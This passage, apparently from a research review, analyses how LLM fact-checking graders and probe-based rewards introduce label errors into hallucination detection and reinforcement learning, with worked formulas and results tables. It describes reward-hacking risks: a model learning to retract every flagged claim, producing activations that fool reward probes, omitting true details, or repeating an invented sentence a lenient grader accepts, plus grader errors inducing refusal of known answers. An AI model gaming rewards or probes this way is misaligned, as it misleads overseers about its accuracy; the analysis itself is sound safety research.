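Even with a perfect probe, an AUC of 0.90 is therefore possible without imitation only if at least 39% of the marked details are false. If the probe's true AUC were 0.95, Claude would have to label about 65% of the details "hallucinated" for the measured score to reach 0.90. Obeso and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can count the labels and find the right row. For comparison, counting Gemini's labels on Gemma's answers by the same rule gives 34.5%, which would limit the AUC without imitation to 0.82. The share for Llama could be higher, since Claude's instructions direct it towards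 details that look made up.

If the count is well below half, either Claude raises fewer false alarms on real answers than on the rewritten Wikipedia passages, or the assumption behind the formula is wrong and the probe can partly predict which true details Claude will reject. The first explanation requires f to be below 10%, because with 34.5% of details labelled "hallucinated", even a perfect probe could not otherwise reach 0.90.

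The difference matters when a team chooses between probes. Suppose 20% of the marked details are false and f is 0.158. A probe that recognised every false detail but did not share Claude's errors would have a measured AUC of 0.81. A second probe that reproduced Claude's labels exactly would have a measured AUC of 1 but a true AUC of 0.92. A team that picks the probe with the highest score against grader labels, as Prasad and colleagues mainly do, would pick the second probe, which is worse.

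### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could take details from real answers and keep the ones that careful people confirm are true. The share of these that the grader labeled "hallucinated" would directly measure f on real answers. The researchers could then compare the probe's scores for the wrongly rejected details with its scores for the correctly accepted ones. If the grader's errors are unpredictable, the AUC between the two groups should be 0.5. An AUC of 0.7 would mean that the probe tends to repeat the grader's false alarms.

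This would take a manageable number of labels. If f is 0.158, 500 true details would include about 79 that the grader wrongly rejected, enough to measure an AUC near 0.5 to within about 0.07. As in any audit of f, some of these details would have to come from archives or personal knowledge instead of the web.

A result above 0.5 would not prove that the probe learned the error from the grader. Facts about the founder of a small library are hard for the grader to look up and for the language model to recall, so even a probe trained on perfect labels might score claims about her as less likely to be true. The researchers could check this by training a second probe on the same activations with labels from people or reference answers. If the first probe separated the two groups better than the second, the extra separation would probably come from the grader's labels.

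Obeso and colleagues trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4's labels, and the probes scored about 0.01 higher when Claude Opus 4 supplied the test labels than when Sonnet did. Their scores should have fallen if they had mainly learned mistakes peculiar to Sonnet. The test can't detect mistakes that both models make, such as rejecting anything the web doesn't mention.

### Training on labels that are known to be wrong

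Researchers can also add errors to the training labels on purpose and measure how much worse the model does on unaltered test labels. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, did this with a model that sorts customer messages, for example by choosing which department should handle a complaint. They trained it on 2,818 messages that a language model had written and labelled, and tested it on 1,065 more.

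In one set of runs, a share of the labels was replaced with other options chosen at random. In another, each replacement was the wrong option that properly trained models most often confuse with the right one.

| Wrong labels added | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 |
| 20%, confusable | −7.4 |

Confusable errors did more than twice as much damage as the same number of random ones. Having them in a fifth of the labels was about as harmful as losing four-fifths of the data. The model reached about 79.5% accuracy when trained on all 2,818 messages with these errors, and 79.8% when trained on only 564 correctly labelled messages.

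Each row comes from a single training run, and the 10% result is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Khan and Misri also note that they used the test messages to identify the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference. Their confusable errors always replaced a given option with the same wrong one, so the experiment can't show whether the harm came from the similarity between the options or the consistency of the errors. Consistency probably matters more for fact-checking, because a grader that can't find local records makes the same mistake every time.

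Real errors seem to fall between the two kinds. When Khan and Misri had an independent model relabel the test messages, its labels differed from the original ones on 3.5% of them. In about half of those cases that involved a choice between named options, the model picked the confusable one.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* comes closer to the problem of factuality. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 examples in which a model answers a question from supplied documents. People labelled the test data, with up to six annotations per example, and the training data comes with four sets of noisy labels. In some sets the errors are random, and in others they depend on the example, as a real grader's errors do. The example-dependent errors significantly reduced detection. Because the test labels came from people, this drop shows that the detector itself got worse. The task is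 still easier to grade than open-web fact-checking, because the annotator is given the evidence.

In the same paper, a classifier trained on HaluEval, where a model had been told to produce the hallucinations, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 99.6%. Similar classifiers reached only 66% to 69% on two benchmarks with natural hallucinations. A team that tests its probe on planted errors may therefore greatly overestimate how well it detects natural ones.

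Systematic errors by the grader can make a probe rank claims in the wrong order, even when random errors would not. If the grader never misses a false claim, the chance that it flags a claim is p + (1 − p)f, where p is the chance that the claim is false and f is the chance that the grader flags it if it is true. When f is the same for every claim, the chance of a flag rises with p, so a probe that learns it from enough examples still ranks claims correctly. But suppose 50% of the film dates a model gives are false and f is 5% for them, while only 10% of its claims about local founders are false and f is 60%. The grader will flag 52.5% of the film dates and 64% of the founder claims. A probe that learns these rates perfectly will score the founder claims as more likely to be false, although they are true far more often, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce this error.

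### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to drop doubtful labels. Prasad and colleagues keep a firm verdict only when two runs of Gemini agree, which removes many random slips but few systematic errors. Khan and Misri's results suggest that discarding a lot of data is acceptable if it removes the systematic errors. A team would need a different signal to find those errors, such as a disagreement between graders from different companies, or a rejection for which the grader found no contrary source.

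Dropping labels also makes the test easier, because the claims on which Gemini contradicts itself are likely to be the difficult ones. A validation set that leaves them out should produce a higher AUC. This is one reason not to treat the AUCs of 0.94 for Gemma and 0.90 for Llama as evidence that the first probe design is better. A team that drops labels from its training data should keep claims like these in its test data and have people label them.

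Another option is to keep all the labels and allow for their errors in the loss. The probe still estimates the probability p that a detail is false, but training compares the label with the probability that the grader would flag the detail, which is f + (1 − f − m)p. Suppose the probe gives Ada Finch a p of 0.05 and her label is "hallucinated". The ordinary loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. With f = 0.158 and m = 0, the chance of a flag is 0.20, and the loss falls to 1.6. Training then pushes the probe's estimate up less, because the loss allows for the chance that the label is a false alarm.

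With a single value of f, this correction mainly improves the probabilities, since the ordinary loss already ranks claims correctly when errors are random and data are plentiful. Correcting the ranking requires separate values of f for different kinds of claim. In the earlier example, if f were known to be 60% for local founders, the probe could recover the correct 10% from the 64% flagged. But someone has to measure that 60%, and a wrong value introduces a new error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* cites 2022 work by Zhu and colleagues in which methods for handling noisy labels did not always help text classifiers and sometimes made the results worse.

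Judging any remedy requires a clean test set, labelled by people with better evidence than the grader had. Suppose a corrected loss stops the probe from flagging true claims about local founders. Its AUC against the grader's labels will fall, because it now disagrees with the grader on those claims. A team without human labels would see a worse score and go back to the old probe.

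## Using the grader, or its imitation, as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs new verdicts throughout training because the model keeps changing and writing new text. Prasad and colleagues rewarded almost ten million short passages in 300 training steps. At that volume, the speed and price of a verdict largely determine what kind of grader a team can use.

Chen and colleagues made a grader that uses search fast enough to call during training. Prasad and colleagues replaced the grader with probes that imitate it. Binary retrieval-augmented reward, a method from 2025, keeps the search but simplifies the score to 1 if the retrieved evidence does not contradict the answer and 0 if it does.

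### Calling a searching grader during training

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering. Their faster version of VeriScore checks only the answer. If it extracts T claims and finds support for F of them, the reward is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail, with a logarithm so that each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. In the third term, B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and the judge's preference count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

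Suppose a description of the library contains 20 claims and the grader finds support for 15. The first term is 15/21, or 0.71. With λ at 0.01, the detail term adds 0.03. If the judge prefers the answer and μ is 0.1, that adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.84.

Chen and colleagues trained models with different combinations of these terms. The results below are averages over six sets of prompts. VeriScore measured precision, and GPT-4o compared the answers with the original model's.

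| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

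The model with the highest precision won the fewest comparisons because it had added true statements that were less relevant to the question. Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and preference as their main model, so their headline results, 23.1 points more precision and 23% more supported claims, come from training without the detail term in the reward.

They also tried direct preference optimisation, which let them use the grader's verdicts without calling it during training. For each prompt, they collected ten answers in advance, picked a pair with clearly different precision, and trained the model to prefer the more precise one. The resulting model reached 67.8% precision but won only 37.8% of comparisons. The closest comparison is the model rewarded for precision alone, since neither used the preference judge. That model, trained with calls to the grader, did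 better by about 2 percentage points in precision and 6 in comparisons won. Much of the main model's advantage in comparisons therefore comes from the preference term.

The grader used 32 of the 72 Nvidia H100 processors, with another 32 for training and 8 for generating answers. With four answers to each of 3,920 prompts, it had to check about 15,700 answers. Checking them one at a time would take 22 hours at five seconds each, or 22 days at the two minutes that the original VeriScore needs. Each answer contains about 40 claims, and VeriScore searches for each one separately, so a run needs roughly 600,000 searches.

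Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, because of the cost. They acknowledge that training against one verification system may teach the model the quirks of that system.

### Replacing the grader with probes

Prasad and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), rewards attempts to repair individual claims, not whole answers. When the detection probes flag a claim by scoring it at least 0.7, the model gets a separate prompt that presents the answer as a student's work, with instructions to maintain, correct or retract the claim. If the probes flag "1958" as the year the library moved, the model might correct it to 1962 or write that it doesn't know the year.

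Two more probes score these attempts, one for corrections and one for retractions. Prasad and colleagues trained them on about 628,000 attempts by the original Gemma, which Gemini had graded using web search. By Gemini's grades, only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the right detail.

The reward depends on what the model did:

- A readable and specific correction earns the probe's estimate of the chance that it succeeded, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. If the correction fails a stricter check of how specific it is, it earns at most 0.65.
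- A readable and specific retraction earns the corresponding estimate minus a variable penalty, limited to the same range and then multiplied by 0.65. It therefore earns between about 0.07 and 0.62.
- Maintaining the claim earns 0, as does a vague attempt.
- An unreadable or badly formatted attempt earns −0.2.

The original Gemma judges whether attempts are readable and specific. The penalty on retractions rises when they make up more than 40% of attempts and falls when they make up less. Retracting is easier than correcting, so without this penalty the model might learn to retract everything.

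The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes each attempt. If they read the model being trained, that model could learn to produce activations that score well without writing better corrections. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the frozen copy prevented this, at least for the length of their run. After training, they used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 attempts. The chosen attempts resolved about 55% of the detected errors whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. Even with a frozen copy, the model can still learn wordings that the probes overrate.

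Probes also gave a better signal than asking Gemma to rate its own output. In one test, the original model made 256 attempts at each flagged claim. Using the probes to choose among them resolved about 34% of the detected errors, compared with 22% when Gemma rated its own attempts from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more.

### What the probes save

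Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward for 300 steps would have cost $344,064, based on 32,768 searches per step at $35 per thousand searches. Computing the rewards with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 processors and cost about $3,818 at $2.40 per processor-hour, roughly a ninetieth as much.

The Gemini figure covers only search fees and assumes that no graded attempts are wasted, so the real cost would have been higher. The probe figure omits the cost of the Gemini labels used to train the probes. At $35 per thousand requests, grading the 659,000 correction and retraction attempts would cost about $23,000, and checking the original claims about $35,000. Adding these brings the first run to about $62,000, a little under a fifth of the Gemini figure. Later runs can reuse the labels, so the saving approaches the reported ratio only if a team trains many times.

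### What the 58% reduction consists of

The reported 58% reduction in hallucinations describes the trained model and the probes working together. Prasad and colleagues divide it into three parts, which their results allow us to express as claims per answer:

| Stage | Claims counted as hallucinated, per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model without inserted corrections | 15.8 | 10 |
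| Corrections inserted while the model writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| Corrected and retracted claims counted as resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points remain if someone uses the trained model without the probes. The largest part comes from inserting corrections into the answer, after which the model makes fewer errors. Much of this effect does not require reinforcement learning. When Prasad and colleagues inserted the original Gemma's corrections, the total reduction was about 31%. Training the model to copy the graded attempts, without reinforcement learning, produced a 39% reduction.

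With corrections inserted, the number of claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1, but the number that Gemini did not reject rose from about 46 to 49.5, so the reduction did not come simply from the model saying less. In about 3% of answers, however, a correction disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case and then repeatedly retracted what it wrote next.

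Gemini supplied the labels for all the probes and also counted the hallucinations in the results. Prasad and colleagues defend this with their manual audit, but without an error rate the audit can't show how much of the 58% is a reduction in false claims. They also tested the trained model on ten standard benchmarks with fixed answers, and its scores hardly changed, apart from a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU. This is good evidence against broad damage, but these benchmarks don't measure whether long answers are true.

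### True claims that the model gives up

The detection probes sometimes flag a claim that Gemini accepts. Prasad and colleagues report how often the model then stands by the claim, which they call the "stable" rate. Before training, the rate was between 29% and 44% across three runs. After training, it was between 0 and 0.1%, because the model had learned to correct or retract practically every claim that the probes flagged.

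This happens because the reward rules give a readable, specific correction 0.1 even when the probe assigns it almost no chance of being right, and give nothing for defending a true claim. The reward probes can't compensate for this, because they were trained only on claims that Gemini had rejected, with no examples where the right response was to leave the claim alone.

If the probes flagged Ada Finch, the model would therefore do better to withdraw her name than to keep the claim that she founded the library. The probes flag about 0.9 accepted claims per answer, compared with 5.4 rejected ones. Prasad and colleagues count every accepted claim that the model changes as a new hallucination, which lowers their headline figure by about five points. If Gemini had also wrongly rejected Ada Finch, they would count the removal of her name as a success.

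A better reward would give credit for keeping a true claim. This requires a second check, since the probes have already flagged the claim. Prasad and colleagues suggest, as future work, using a more expensive verifier when the probes are uncertain. This could be affordable here because the model makes 32 attempts at each flagged claim, and the verifier could check the claim once instead of grading every attempt. That would take about 307,000 searches over 300 steps and cost around $11,000.

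### How random errors affect the reward

Suppose a grader's errors are random and each accepted claim earns 1. A true claim then earns 1 − f on average and a false claim earns m. Writing truth as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one gives

expected reward = m + (1 − f − m) × truth

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for whole answers that are either right or wrong. The formula also holds for precision, if "truth" is the share of an answer's claims that are true. As long as f + m is less than 1, a more accurate answer still has a higher expected reward, but random errors shrink the differences in expected reward between answers.

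The human audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues implies an f of about 27% and an m of about 4%, measured against the evidence VeriScore had retrieved. At these rates, the expected difference in measured precision between two answers is 69% of the true difference. An answer in which 90% of the claims are true has an expected precision of 0.66, and one in which 70% are true has 0.52. If both contain 20 claims, the better answer gets the higher score about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. A training run compares thousands of answers, so the model can still learn from these scores, but it needs more comparisons than it would with a perfect grader.

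The grader's errors also shrink the reported gains. If those error rates applied to Chen and colleagues' models before and after training, the 23.1-point gain in measured precision would correspond to a true gain of about 33 points. That is doubtful, because training changes what the model writes, and the trained model may favour claims that are easier to verify.

When a reward has several terms, random errors also change the balance between them. In Chen and colleagues' formula, winning the preference comparison adds 0.1 to the reward. That equals about 10 points of precision in a long answer with a perfect grader, but about 14 with these error rates, because the fact-checker's errors shrink only the precision and detail terms. A team that sets μ, the weight on preference, without allowing for this gives preference more influence than it intended.

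### When one rejected claim fails the whole answer

Errors do much more damage if an answer earns 1 only when the grader accepts every claim in it. Suppose all 20 claims in an answer are true and the grader's false alarm rate is 0.158, as in the planted-error test by Obeso and colleagues. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts all 20 claims is

(1 − 0.158)²⁰ = 0.842²⁰ ≈ 0.03

A perfect answer would fail about 97% of the time. If the model writes four perfect answers to the same question, there is an 88% chance that all four get a reward of 0, and subtracting the group's average then leaves nothing to learn from. If one passes, training makes it more likely and the other three less likely, although all four are equally good.

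This rule also favours short answers. A correct answer with five claims passes 42% of the time, about 13 times as often as one with 20. The model could therefore raise its reward by leaving out true details. Precision doesn't have this problem, because one false alarm among 20 claims lowers the reward by only about a twentieth.

Binary retrieval-augmented reward fails an answer only if the evidence contradicts it, so an answer can still pass when a search finds nothing about Ada Finch. This matters because most unsupported claims are not contradicted. In the human check of VeriScore by Song and colleagues, the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims. If the same proportion of false alarms are contradictions, the evidence wrongly contradicts a true claim about 1% of the time, and a correct answer with 20 claims passes 82% of the time.

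The drawback is that many invented details also pass, because no page contradicts them. Suppose the grader finds a contradiction for only 30% of false claims, so that m is 70%. That would be a very poor fact-checker for individual claims, but it can still recognise an answer with many errors:

| False claims among 20 | Passes if every claim needs support (f = 15.8%, m = 0) | Passes if nothing is contradicted (f = 1%, m = 70%) |
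|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 58% |
| 5 | 0% | 14% |

The second rule is much better at distinguishing a correct answer from one with five errors, because each false claim gives the grader another chance to find a contradiction. It still works poorly on subjects where the web has too little information to contradict false claims. It also gives full marks to an answer that makes no checkable claims, so a team needs some other way to reward useful detail.

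### Correcting the reward

If a team knows f and m, it can try to undo the effect of random errors. Cai and colleagues tested two corrections. Their backward correction replaces each reward of 0 or 1 with

corrected reward = (reward − m) ÷ (1 − f − m)

This applies the idea behind the correction for measured shares to every reward. With f at 20% and m at 10%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. The average reward is then exactly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. But if f + m is close to 1, the division produces very large rewards and training becomes unstable.

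Their forward correction needs only f. It multiplies the training update by f for an accepted answer and by f − 1 for a rejected one. If f is 20%, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer has an 80% chance of the first weight and a 20% chance of the second, so its average weight is zero. An incorrect answer has a negative average weight, −0.7 if m is 10%. The model therefore improves by moving away from incorrect answers, and the grader's false alarms do not, on average, push it away from correct ones.

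A team can easily cancel these corrections by accident. Many training programs subtract the group's average from each reward and then divide by the group's standard deviation. Each correction multiplies the rewards by one constant and adds another, and these two operations remove both constants. Cai and colleagues therefore omit the division when they apply their corrections.

They tested the corrections mainly on mathematics. In one experiment, the original reward came from a program that compared final answers with a reference and sometimes rejected correct answers in an unusual form, such as 12/36 instead of 1/3. To estimate f, the share of correct answers that the program rejected, they used a small language model to recheck a random tenth of the rejected answers. For example, if the program accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, the model rechecks 60. If it overturns 9 of those, about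 90 of the 600 rejections were wrong, and f is 90 ÷ (400 + 90), or about 18%. This calculation assumes that the program never accepts a wrong answer.

The following figures are average scores on six mathematics tests, in percent. The last column combines the second opinions with the forward correction.

| Model | No training | Program as reward | Model judge as reward | Program with second opinions and correction |
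|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

The correction improved on the program alone by between 1.4 and 2.4 points. Using a language model as the judge gave worse results than the program for all four models, and it left Llama-3.2-3B worse than it was before training. This is weak evidence about a frontier model with web search, because the judge was small and graded mathematics, but it shows that training on a poor reward can do harm.

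The gains were larger when Cai and colleagues added errors themselves. In one test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the reward wrongly accepted 20% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This is encouraging because the corrections assume a single value of f, which did not hold in this test.

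It is less clear why the corrections help so much. Purely random errors don't change the average direction of training, and the backward correction mostly changes the size of each step. In Cai and colleagues' version, the program subtracts the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group. The subtraction cancels the m in the numerator, so f and m affect only the scale, through the divisor 1 − f − m. Some of the benefit may therefore come from no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training on uncorrected rewards, also without that division, would separate this effect from that of the correction.

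The corrections also don't transfer directly to long factual answers, because Cai and colleagues corrected a single verdict on each answer, whereas Chen and colleagues' reward combines dozens of verdicts with a preference judgement. A factuality team could still estimate f in the same way, by sending a random sample of rejected claims to a better judge. That judge would need the minute book from the town archive to check the claims about Ada Finch, while in mathematics it only needs to recognise that 12/36 equals 1/3. Cai and colleagues also show that a bias remains, even when the average value of f is correct, if the grader's errors depend on what the model writes as well as on whether it is right.

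## What a trained model takes over from its grader's mistakes

Random errors mostly slow training down, but a grader that keeps rejecting true claims about the founders of small institutions repeatedly pushes the model away from such claims. The damage depends on how the model generalises. It might drop only Ada Finch's name or stop naming local founders altogether.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to find out which of a grader's mistakes spread beyond the training questions. The models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered short quiz questions from memory or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Most runs trained on 750 questions, repeated about five times, and then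 tested the model on about 750 new ones. A penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

The runs differed mainly in where the verdicts came from. Some used an answer key, while others used one of five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which judged answers from memory, without web search or a reference answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was used as a stronger grader, and another variant let Qwen3.5-9B, one of the five open models, see the reference answer. Yue and Vance also built artificial graders whose errors they placed by hand, which let them test what caused an effect.

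### How strict the graders were

Each small grader gave a probability that an answer was correct. With the usual threshold of 0.5, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and models trained on its labels learned to answer nearly everything. To teach the models to decline to answer more often, Yue and Vance raised the threshold until a grader accepted only 50% or 35% of the answers. They also tried a milder "matched" setting, in which the grader accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

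If a share ρ of the answers is right and a strict grader accepts only a smaller share A, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right answers, however accurately it ranks them. Llama got 83% of its answers right on PopQA, whose questions are built from templates such as "What is the capital of X?". At the strictest setting, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 37% of Llama's answers, so it had to reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or 55%, of the right ones. For example, it gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected the answer because the threshold was 0.98.

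Graders that search usually give verdicts instead of probabilities, but a team can make them strict in a similar way. Obeso and colleagues count claims labeled "insufficient information" as hallucinated, so their rule also rejects claims that the grader has not found to be false.

### Verdicts on single answers

A lenient grader accepts some wrong answers, and the model memorises them. A grader accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its labels more often than other graders did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones. Yue and Vance confirmed this with an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for a model to learn. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, which is about the rate expected by chance.

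The memorising began only when a question came up a second time, and it had roughly doubled by the fifth. Chen and colleagues used about one round of checked answers per prompt, so their model had little chance to memorise mistakes this way.

Correct verdicts also affected only the questions they were given on. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with the untrained model following a simple rule. Under this rule, the untrained model sampled 32 answers to every question and said "I don't know" where the fewest samples agreed, as often as the trained model did. They scored both by true reward, the training reward recalculated with correct verdicts, on a scale of 0 to 100. On average, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those trained with the reference-assisted grader 1.0 above, both within the margin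 of error.

These models corrected some answers to new questions, but most of these corrections also occurred in models trained without outside knowledge. The better graders' knowledge accounted for about one extra correct answer in a hundred. Yue and Vance's explanation is that a reward can only choose among answers the model already gives, and the grader isn't available when the model gets a new question. Training mainly taught the model to act on its own uncertainty without having to sample 32 answers.

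A habit of answering can spread much further, because it applies to any question. One artificial grader accepted most wrong answers of at least five words, and the models trained on its labels wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Such a habit can also improve accuracy. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, rewarded a reasoning model when a grader found its answer equivalent to a reference answer. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 18.9% to 23.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning, and to 28.3% when training also steered the model to start with a direct answer. Without any training, forcing the first few words of a direct answer had already raised accuracy to 20.7%, so some of the gain came from how the model used knowledge it already had.

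When a grader has no reference answer, the model it trains can learn to repeat answers that the grader wrongly accepts. In one of Yue and Vance's runs, a smaller model trained without the penalty for drifting answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its grader accepted. The penalty also matters for the reassuring results, since two Llama runs trained without it on a lenient grader's verdicts ended with about half the original accuracy.

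### How eleven rejections removed a category

The most damaging grading mistakes were concentrated in particular kinds of question. Llama's 750 PopQA training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 correctly, but Qwen3.5-9B, grading at its strictest setting, rejected 11 of those answers.

Yue and Vance then tested the trained models on the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former capitals. After training, it replied "I don't know" when asked about 98% of those 187, but still answered almost every question about a present-day country. With three other graders at the same setting, that share was 89–94%. For Qwen2.5, it ranged from 53% to 82%, depending on the grader.

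Training with the four strict graders made Llama refuse questions about former states whose capitals it could usually still give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the trained models gave the right capital for 95% of the former states they had refused to answer about.

Yue and Vance trained on fixed copies of the grader's rejections instead of the live grader, then changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers to show that those verdicts caused the loss. The strict copy in the table came from Mistral-Nemo-12B and the milder one from Qwen3.5-9B at the matched setting.

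| Training answers rejected, of 12 | Llama, strict copy | Qwen2.5, strict copy | Llama, milder copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The percentages are the shares of known former capitals that the model refused. With the strict copy, rejecting four answers out of 750 was enough to make Llama refuse most of these capitals. The runs varied, and Llama still refused 54% in one of the two runs where none of the twelve answers was rejected. The comparison is clearer with the milder copy, where the model refused at least 79% in all three runs with the twelve answers rejected and at most 13% in the runs with them accepted.

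The trained models also treated the two kinds of capital more differently than their graders did. OLMo-2-13B, another of the strict graders, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained on its labels refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. A grader's error rate on a category is therefore a poor estimate of how often the trained model will refuse questions in that category.

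This loss occurred even without repetition, unlike the memorising of wrong answers. On another quiz set, models that saw 3,840 questions once took over about as many of the strict grader's rejections as models that saw 750 questions five times. A long-answer method that uses each prompt once would therefore still be at risk of this loss.

The loss also affected questions of the form "In what country is X?" On 2,569 new PopQA questions, Llama models trained with the strict graders refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 attempts. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. Strictness therefore explains some of the loss, but the graders' choice of which answers to reject roughly doubled it.

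### Why averages and voting missed it

Accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not show the problem because a category the model stops answering can be a small part of a test. The 750 new PopQA questions contained only 11 former capitals that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 adds 1.5 percentage points to the refusal rate and lowers the true reward by about 0.7 points, which is less than the usual difference between two runs with the same grader.

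The following results are for Llama on PopQA. The last column comes from the separate test on former capitals.

| Source of the reward | True reward | "I don't know" | Wrong answers | Known former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 7% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, usual threshold | 81.7 | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, matched setting | 81.0 | 26% | 6% | 42% |
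| Qwen3.5-9B, accepts 35% | 69.0 | 61% | 0% | 98% |
| Llama's own majority answer | 82.9 | 20% | 7% | 11% |

A team would probably notice the damage at the strictest setting, because the model refuses most questions. At the matched setting, the model loses 42% of the former capitals on average, and between 10% and 68% in individual runs. A team could miss this loss because the setting looks like a sensible choice, with nearly the same reward as the usual threshold and a third as many wrong answers.

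Even at the strictest setting, total refusals did not reveal the category. Across the three quiz sets, models trained with strict graders withheld about 25.5 answers they knew per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and refused equally often overall. The graders' particular errors moved refusals from some kinds of question to others without increasing the total.

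A majority vote of five graders did not help, because the graders rejected the same correct answers, and a vote, like a second run of one grader, does not remove shared errors. On PopQA, when one grader rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The vote distinguished right from wrong answers better than any single grader, but when Yue and Vance made it equally strict, it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. After training on the vote's labels, Qwen2.5 refused 85% of the questions about former capitals and Llama refused 95%.

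A vote can still be useful if a team uses the vote's better accuracy to accept more right answers. Under a looser rule, the five graders rejected only two of Qwen2.5's twelve answers and four of Llama's, but Yue and Vance did not train a model with that rule.

### Using the model's own majority answer

If outside knowledge adds so little on new questions, a model might not need a grader to learn when to refuse. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the model before training it. If at least 20 agreed, they used the majority answer as the answer key, even if it was wrong. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

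Across both models and all three quiz sets, training with this reward gave results 0.2 points lower than training with the real answer key (95% interval: 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). The reward required 24,000 short samples before training, while a run with a live grader could call the grader up to 30,720 times. Models trained with this reward still refused 9–11% of the former capitals, because their own uncertainty also varies by category.

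The method works only if agreement among a model's samples is a sign of accuracy. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 was so overconfident that its answers were right half the time only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed. When only 20 had to agree, training rewarded many answers that were more likely to be wrong than right, and the model ended 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 fixed this, but finding the right threshold requires some questions with known answers. Better graders also kept a modest advantage. Models trained on Sonnet's labels averaged 2.0 points more than those trained on their own majority answers, and models trained on the reference-assisted grader's labels averaged 3.1 points more.

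### How far this applies to graders that search

With Sonnet as the grader, none of the six PopQA runs caused a loss of known capitals, so the striking results come from weaker graders. But giving a grader the right answers did not by itself prevent losses. When Yue and Vance showed Qwen3.5-9B the reference answers but made it accept only 35%, Llama refused about 73% of the former capitals. All the clear losses occurred at settings that forced a grader to reject at least 22% of right answers, and none occurred where this share was below 5%.

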